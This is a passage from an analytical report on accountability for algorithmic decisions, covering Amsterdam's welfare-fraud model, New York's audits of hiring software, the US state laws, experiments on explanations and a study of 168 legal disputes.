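Suppose exactly 50% of applicants in the training data needed an investigation, but only 7% of new applicants did. In the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 0.07 / 0.93 adjusts them for the new applicants and gives 0.096. So even if every factor still worked as before, a new applicant at the threshold would have about a 9% chance of needing an investigation, rather than 56%. For the threshold to mark a 56% chance among new applicants, the city would have needed to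 set it at about 0.94.

A reader of the table of contributions would find nothing wrong with it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Rotterdam had much the same problem, since about half of its training cases involved irregularities, compared with 21% in the random sample.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but wouldn't necessarily have removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain. The city had chosen its weights to balance one set of past cases, and those weights may have overcorrected when used on the people who applied in 2023. Chance may also have contributed.

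Like the New York bail records, the training data showed outcomes only for people who had already been selected, in this case for investigation, so the model could be poor at separating suspicious files from ordinary ones. The answers treated as correct were city staff's judgements about whether an application deserved investigation, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. As with arrests in the COMPAS data, the model could repeat any bias in these judgements and still appear accurate in tests.

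### What a pilot can test

A live pilot reveals problems that tests on old cases miss, because it uses the current mix of applicants and the actual threshold, and staff have to work with the results. HMRC's pilot gave misleading results because the procedure changed afterwards. Amsterdam's pilot was useful because it showed, before the city made the model permanent, that the earlier test results no longer held.

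But a pilot puts the burden of testing on the people in it. The city had already tested the first version without consequences for applicants, and it could have tested the reweighted version the same way on new applications. That would probably have revealed the excess flags before anyone had to hand over bank statements. The city could also have assigned applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, which would have made the comparison much more convincing.

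Neither method shows what both the model and the caseworkers miss. The city could have learned this only by investigating a random sample of applications that nobody had flagged, which would have burdened many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Success or warning?

On the favourable reading, Amsterdam tested an idea, found that it didn't work and dropped it. De Koning had liked the project because the city was prepared to learn that the idea might fail. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, while Amsterdam stopped after fewer than 1,600 applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was less happy with the decision to stop, because the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, likewise asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff.

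Critics think the city should never have tried to build the model. De Zwart doubts that it is legitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, however well the city tests the model. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that caseworkers discriminate too, which she said the council had always maintained. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients, and thought a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate didn't address the main problem.

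Amnesty International (2023) called for a binding human rights test for public-sector algorithms and criticised the government for not banning opaque ones. Such a ban wouldn't have stopped Smart Check, which was readable, and the city had carried out a human rights assessment. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts raises a harder objection, that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all.

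The favourable reading is right that testing prevented a bad model from spreading. But it doesn't answer the council's objection about proportionality, because even an unbiased model would have led to investigations of some honest people. The acceptable number of such investigations is a political question, and councillor Elisabeth IJmker complained that the city had never properly debated it.

### After Smart Check

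Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to autumn 2024. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam listed its safeguards against bias among staff. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city doesn't ask about religion or origin. These may help, but none of them would show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often than men. Complaints wouldn't show it either. The city had recorded only four since 2020 whose description mentioned discrimination, and an applicant who faces a needless investigation can't see how often others face one.

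Dutch authorities haven't given up on algorithms. In October 2023, the City of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable. The national agency that houses asylum seekers has been testing GeoMatch, which assigns recognised refugees to places where they should have the best chance of finding work. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that researchers and journalists doubt that it does this and warn of discrimination.

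Amsterdam has used an algorithm since July 2025 to help people with low incomes get relief from municipal taxes. The algorithm picks out applications that qualify, and a member of staff always makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. De Zwart had suggested a more ambitious algorithm that would find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

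## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish test results for their hiring software every year, but lets them keep using the software whatever the results are. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested Smart Check by choice and dropped it when the results were bad. Under the New York law, rejected applicants get no reasons, but they do get a public record of how often the software selects people of each sex and race.

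### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend candidates, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines that condition narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not searching a database for people to invite to apply, because they aren't yet applicants.

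An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the city doesn't vet auditors. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice that it uses the tool, and list the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer needn't provide one unless another law requires it. Candidates can ask what type of data the tool uses and where the data comes from, but the law doesn't entitle them to their own scores.

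Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 200 women and 30 of 100 men for interview. The rates are 20% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

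Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no particular action from employers if the results look bad, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audits' biggest omission is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Suppose the job requires an electrician's licence, which exactly 40 of the women and 30 of the men hold. A tool that selected those 70 people would have an impact ratio of 0.67, while a lottery would tend towards 1.00. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app were equally wrong about everyone, its impact ratios would be perfect. Nobody has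 to compare the software's choices with how people later performed at work, so the published figures don't show how often those choices were correct.

The ratio can also miss discrimination. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit under the New York law could have missed a case that Consumer Reports mentions, in which a tutoring company settled a federal claim that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

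For small groups, the impact ratio depends mostly on chance. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest minorities the least information about how a tool affects them.

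### Other employers' data

An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided it contributed its own data or hasn't used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. This can produce a bad ratio from equal treatment:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1.00 |
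| Employer B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67 |

Neither employer favours men. The pooled ratio is low because most of the women applied to Employer A, which rejects nearly everybody.

Pooling can also hide a problem. Suppose large employers together select 270 of 900 women and 270 of 900 men, and a small one selects 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. The small employer's own ratio is 0.33, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.93.

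### Few audits to find

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents in autumn 2023. Posing as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about other jobs, such as warehouse work.

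The study can't show that the 95% of employers without a visible audit broke the law. An employer in this group might not use such software, or might use it but have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It might also have an audit that it posted somewhere obscure or chose not to post. The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered every employer without a visible audit, to 100%, if it covered none of them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

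The cause is the law's definition of "substantially". Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. One weights the score at 40%, and experience and education at 30% each. The other weights experience at 40%, and the score and education at 30% each. Only the first needs an audit, although the score could easily decide who gets an interview at both. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no way to challenge an employer's view that it isn't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

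The audits that employers posted were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers also have a strong reason to withhold bad results, because anyone who wants to sue could use a posted ratio of 0.6 as evidence. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

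A simple improvement would be to require every employer to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. Some employers already volunteer such statements. Applicants still couldn't check whether a statement was true, but anyone could see when an employer had broken the rule by posting neither.

### What auditors and employers say

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it worked well. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

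Getting the data was often difficult. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor said that the guidance barely mentions sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half female, an assumption that cannot produce a valid impact ratio.

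Some interviewees did see benefits. One auditor said the work had got clients thinking about responsible use of AI and given their staff a document they could use to question it.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring software in response to the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it, and that two removed audits they had posted. One firm told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the software. Human recruiters may be more or less fair, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

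### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of 12 test calls by the Comptroller's staff reached the right place.

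Two complaints are weak evidence that employers are complying, because applicants may not recognise a violation. They are often unaware that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that waits for complaints will therefore tend to receive the fewest about the employers that disclose the least. HMRC learned of its faulty travel data from claimants' calls, but those claimants had lost a payment and had a letter explaining why, while rejected job applicants usually have neither sign of a problem.

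DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither step changes which tools need an audit or what the audit measures.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Eightfold AI sells software that rates applicants from zero to five for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. In 2024, Columbia News Service pictured it among companies with published audits. Two job applicants sued it in California in January 2026, alleging that it compiled data on more than a billion workers and that low-ranked candidates were rejected before any person saw their applications. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that they don't claim the algorithm was biased. Their complaint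 is about secret reports on individuals, which an audit with perfect impact ratios would not address.

They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets US borrowers check their credit files. An employer needs an applicant's permission to use a consumer report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. If Eightfold's data left out two years of her work history, she could dispute this before she was rejected. Most of the rights to explanation in credit and welfare would help her only later.

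Eightfold disputes the claims. The case moved to federal court, and in April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it only supplies software, which employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide. The plaintiffs say that the software also draws on sources such as social media profiles, which would weaken that defence.

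Even if the plaintiffs win, Eightfold might not have to show that its scores predict anything. The act requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, but judges could disagree, as they did in *Ewert*, about whether this requirement covers predictions as well as the facts on file.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops that duty. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on explanation instead. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the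 AI company x.AI could delay it.

The Colorado law covers any output that affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, so it would cover the employer that gave its score a weight of 30%. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, an employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can ask for the sources of her data, correct factual errors, and request a review by a person who can change the result, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

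The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to see them. The state attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that could make the disclosures more specific. Applicants can demand correction of the facts behind a score or prediction, but not of the score or prediction itself. They can't sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted for an additional two-fifths of a staff position. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether the software works.

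California's main employment rules have applied since October 2025 and put more weight on results. An employer can be liable if its software has a disparate impact, and it must keep the software's decision data for at least four years. The rules encourage employers to test for bias but don't require it, because a court can consider whether an employer tested its software, how well, and what it did about the results. The employment lawyers Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues describe these tests as a requirement. The rules don't give a rejected applicant an explanation, but the state's privacy regulator adopted separate rules in 2025 that are due to let people ask about the logic of some automated decisions from January 2027.

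Unlike New York's law, California law can also apply to vendors. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under the state's discrimination law go ahead against Workday, a large supplier of screening software, partly because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

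California's law comes closest to requiring evidence that a tool picks people who can do the job. If an employer's software has a disparate impact, the employer has to show that its use is related to the job and necessary for the business, much as US lenders had to justify disparate impacts under the old effects test. That is hard to do without evidence that high scorers perform better at work. But applicants have to show the disparity first, and for that they need selection rates for whole groups, which New York employers have reason not to post.

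## What experiments and 168 legal disputes show

A single case can show that an explanation or a test exposed an error, but experiments and large collections of disputes give a better idea of how often that happens. In most of the experiments, volunteers act as officials who receive a system's advice and decide whether to follow it, so the experiments are more informative about officials than about the people affected by the decisions.

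### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at noticing a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In the experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's formula, which in the original version added $350,000 for each bathroom. Near the end, participants had to price an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high.

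| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | Original test | People corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no clear difference with it |

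Judging by the test statistics, the effect was small to moderate where it appeared, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers varied). The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, which would explain why a simple warning removed the effect.

Seeing the formula did help people predict the model's output when the formula had only two factors. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice it. So experts who were looking for a fault found it in the formula, but lay people busy with another task did not.

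In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether reviews were positive or answer law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each group. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the researchers also highlighted the words behind the answer, accuracy was 88%. Explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often whether or not it was correct, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

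Overall accuracy can hide this. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about 8. If explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the 8, people would gain about 0.8 correct answers in the first group and lose 0.8 in the second, so their total would barely change. If each review were a benefit claim, those 8 would be the claimants who most needed an official to disagree with the system.

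Both experiments are several years old, but recent work mostly agrees with them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same advice without explanations. With a gain of 0.09, an average person given explanations would do better than about 54% of people given only the advice. The gain was 0.28 in the least careful studies and 0.05, which could be due to chance, in those with a low risk of bias. Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested for credit scores, had an effect of −0.02, although none of these studies measured whether they help someone contest a decision. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of explanations that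 highlight parts of an image, found that performance depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and little on the explanations.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies and offers a more hopeful interpretation. It compared people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In studies that gave explanations but never told participants which answers were correct, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies that gave both explanations and this feedback, it did better by about 0.3, though the range of uncertainty includes zero. If this is right, explanations are most useful to people who can also see the system's track record.

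However, only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was correct, and explanations still did not improve their overall accuracy. Officials often don't get this feedback. A lender, for example, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Crowd workers are also an imperfect substitute for officials, who know more about their field and may worry about being blamed.

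### What people do with an accuracy figure

Telling people a model's accuracy is easier than explaining the model, but they don't always use the figure well. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Any stated accuracy made people trust the predictions more, even 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Restating the figure as a frequency, such as 5 correct predictions in 10, nearly removed this effect.

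Other results conflict. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), giving people guidelines and an accuracy figure did not significantly raise their trust. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises a 2019 experiment in which both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and a 2023 study of loan decisions in which the stated accuracy made no significant difference. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that trust depended more on the model's accuracy than on whether its explanations were faithful. This is partly reassuring, but it also suggests that people may not notice when an explanation is false.

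More fundamentally, an overall accuracy figure doesn't show an official which outputs to doubt. A calibrated probability for each case gives her at least a rough idea. In a visual reasoning task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain in people's accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. Those who also saw probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered best from the AI's errors, but the differences between the types of additional support could have been due to chance. A policy of automating only some of the decisions performed better.

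### The person the decision is about

An affected person has a different task from an official. She needs to understand one decision, judge whether it was fair and perhaps challenge it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary people's understanding. Their participants found it much harder to make predictions from a formula with eight visible factors than from one with two. This suggests that people may struggle with SCHUFA's 12 criteria, though adding up the points on your own file is easier than predicting a price.

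*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) examined how fair people consider automated decisions. Participants read about people affected by such decisions, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account. The explanations came in several styles, including a list of factors with the influence of each. The style mattered mainly when the same participant saw several of them. When participants saw only one style, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. A real applicant usually gets one explanation, so its style may matter less to her than what happened to her. The study did not test whether explanations accurately reflected how the decisions were made, so a comforting but false one could have made a decision seem just as fair.

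René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied students whose own work had gone through a peer grading system. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them more detail reduced their trust again. Greater trust could harm students if it stops them from challenging a wrong grade. Neither study followed anyone through an appeal.

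### Explanations and evidence in 168 disputes

Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* looks at what happened when people did challenge decisions. He collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, mostly in the United States, using legal databases, regulators' records and journalism. Of these, 120 had ended.

His main distinction is between an explanation and evidence that can test it. If a bank tells Aisha that her debt-to-income ratio is too high, she has an explanation. To test it, she must be able to check the figures the bank used, compare herself with similar applicants or see what the system does with different figures.

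Stewart recorded full access if claimants obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they had outputs or could infer patterns from group data. Stewart counted a case as won if it ended in a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
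| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Claimants with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), and those without won 1 of 11 (9%). The one win without access was in California, where the unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among claimants with access, 94% won after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. The four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

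The six losses with full access were all claims against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He concludes that a claimant needs both evidence and a law that recognises her complaint. (Courts dismissed several of these claims before the two sides had exchanged any evidence, so "full access" seems generous.)

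### Why the 93% is hard to interpret

Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants may give up once the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong.

These effects could produce the whole pattern. Suppose there are 100 strong claims, which always win, and 100 weak ones, which always lose. If 90 of the strong claimants and 10 of the weak ones get access to evidence, 90% of those with access will win, compared with 10% of those without, even though access did not affect any outcome.

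Stewart's coding makes this worse. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. A case could therefore count as having access partly because it was strong. He also did all the coding himself, and nobody else checked it. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he made the same judgement about access in 47 of them, which shows only that he was consistent.

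Some of his labels are doubtful. He lists the SyRI case and CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria as wins with full access. But the Dutch court couldn't examine SyRI's risk model, and CK was suing because the company hadn't given her enough information. Both cases succeeded largely because of what an organisation had withheld. Moving these two to the group without access would raise that group's success rate from 1 in 11 to 3 in 13, or 23%. The dataset also omits the Houston teachers, who obtained a settlement after arguing that they couldn't check their scores. His totals differ slightly from the case list in the appendix, which adds up to 94 wins in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without.

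A "win" also didn't necessarily help a specific person. The list includes Ewert's declaration, which reversed no decision about him, and the Apple Card investigation, which found no unlawful discrimination. Many other entries are regulators' actions or internal audits, such as Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool.

The comparison of explanations is weaker still. Almost everyone with access won, so a good explanation had little room to improve the result. At the usual 95% confidence level, four losses in four cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%.

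It is still plausible that people need something they can check. No notice, however clear, would have let anyone in Arkansas find the missing diabetes code. The 168 disputes are consistent with this idea, but they can't show how many more people would succeed if they had access.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own file and see the results, much as Huang and Grote suggest. He also sets out a procedure, in which a person would have 30 days after a refusal to ask for access. She could make up to 50 queries to the version of the model used in her case, and she would see the score for each but not the model's workings. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, there would be a legal presumption in her favour. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so she wouldn't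 have to invent every test herself.

His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom an employer's software rejects with a score of 0.42, when she needed 0.60:

| Change to Maria's application | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 |
| She graduated in 2011, not 1991 | 0.71 |
| Her name is Michael Gordon, not Maria Gonzalez | 0.58 |
| She lists newer software tools in place of older ones | 0.69 |

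Changing the graduation year turns Maria's rejection into a pass, which is good evidence that the system is sensitive to age. Maria could therefore appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. The result for software tools is weaker evidence, because someone who knows the newer tools may be a better candidate. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant and leaves this to whoever decides the appeal.

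He would also allow an appeal if a change moved someone by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. This threshold looks too easy to reach. He estimates that about 8% of changes would trigger a review even if the threshold were 20 points. If the changes were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 98% chance of triggering at least one review (1 − 0.92^50). They wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but most people who used all their queries could probably appeal. Reviewers might then struggle to pick out the serious complaints. One solution would be to let only the standard queries trigger an appeal automatically.

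An organisation could cheat by making its system behave well only during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests that regulators make unannounced checks. For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests, since fraudsters could otherwise learn how to avoid suspicion. A benefit claimant would therefore have to find a representative to run tests for her.

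The right would help people find irrelevant factors that influenced a decision. It would also help them find errors in their data, if they thought to enter the correct figures. Like New York's audits, it wouldn't show whether the software picks people who can do the job.

### A right that few people use

Probably few people would use such a right. According to Stewart, US consumers file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people with active credit. He puts access requests under the GDPR at 2 to 5 a year for every 1,000 people. Neither figure measures how many people who did not file a dispute or request had an error in their file.

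A study of disputes can therefore look encouraging while most errors remain. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people and 4% of them challenge the decision. If all 20 win, the success rate will be 100%, but 480 people will still be wrongly refused. The study could also understate the value of the right, because one of the 20 challenges might expose a fault that had affected the 480 who didn't challenge, as Ethel Jacobs's case did in Arkansas. Laboratory experiments miss both possibilities because participants don't have to decide whether a challenge is worth the trouble.

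A randomised trial with real decisions would be more informative. A lender could send everyone it refuses the legally required notice and give randomly chosen groups something extra, such as the data it used, a chance to test the model, or the model's precision for people with similar scores. Reviewers who didn't know which group each person was in would then check all the files, including those of people who never complained. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that the lender corrected, but the reviewers would also need to count the correct refusals it overturned.

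The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong and the extra help raises the share corrected from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need about 200 wrong refusals, which means about 4,000 refusals per group. To study faults that affect many people at once, researchers would have to randomise whole lenders or benefits offices, because a discovery by one applicant could lead the lender to correct everyone's decision, including those in the comparison group. Reviewers might also disagree about which predictions were wrong, so clerical errors like Aisha's would be the easiest place to start.
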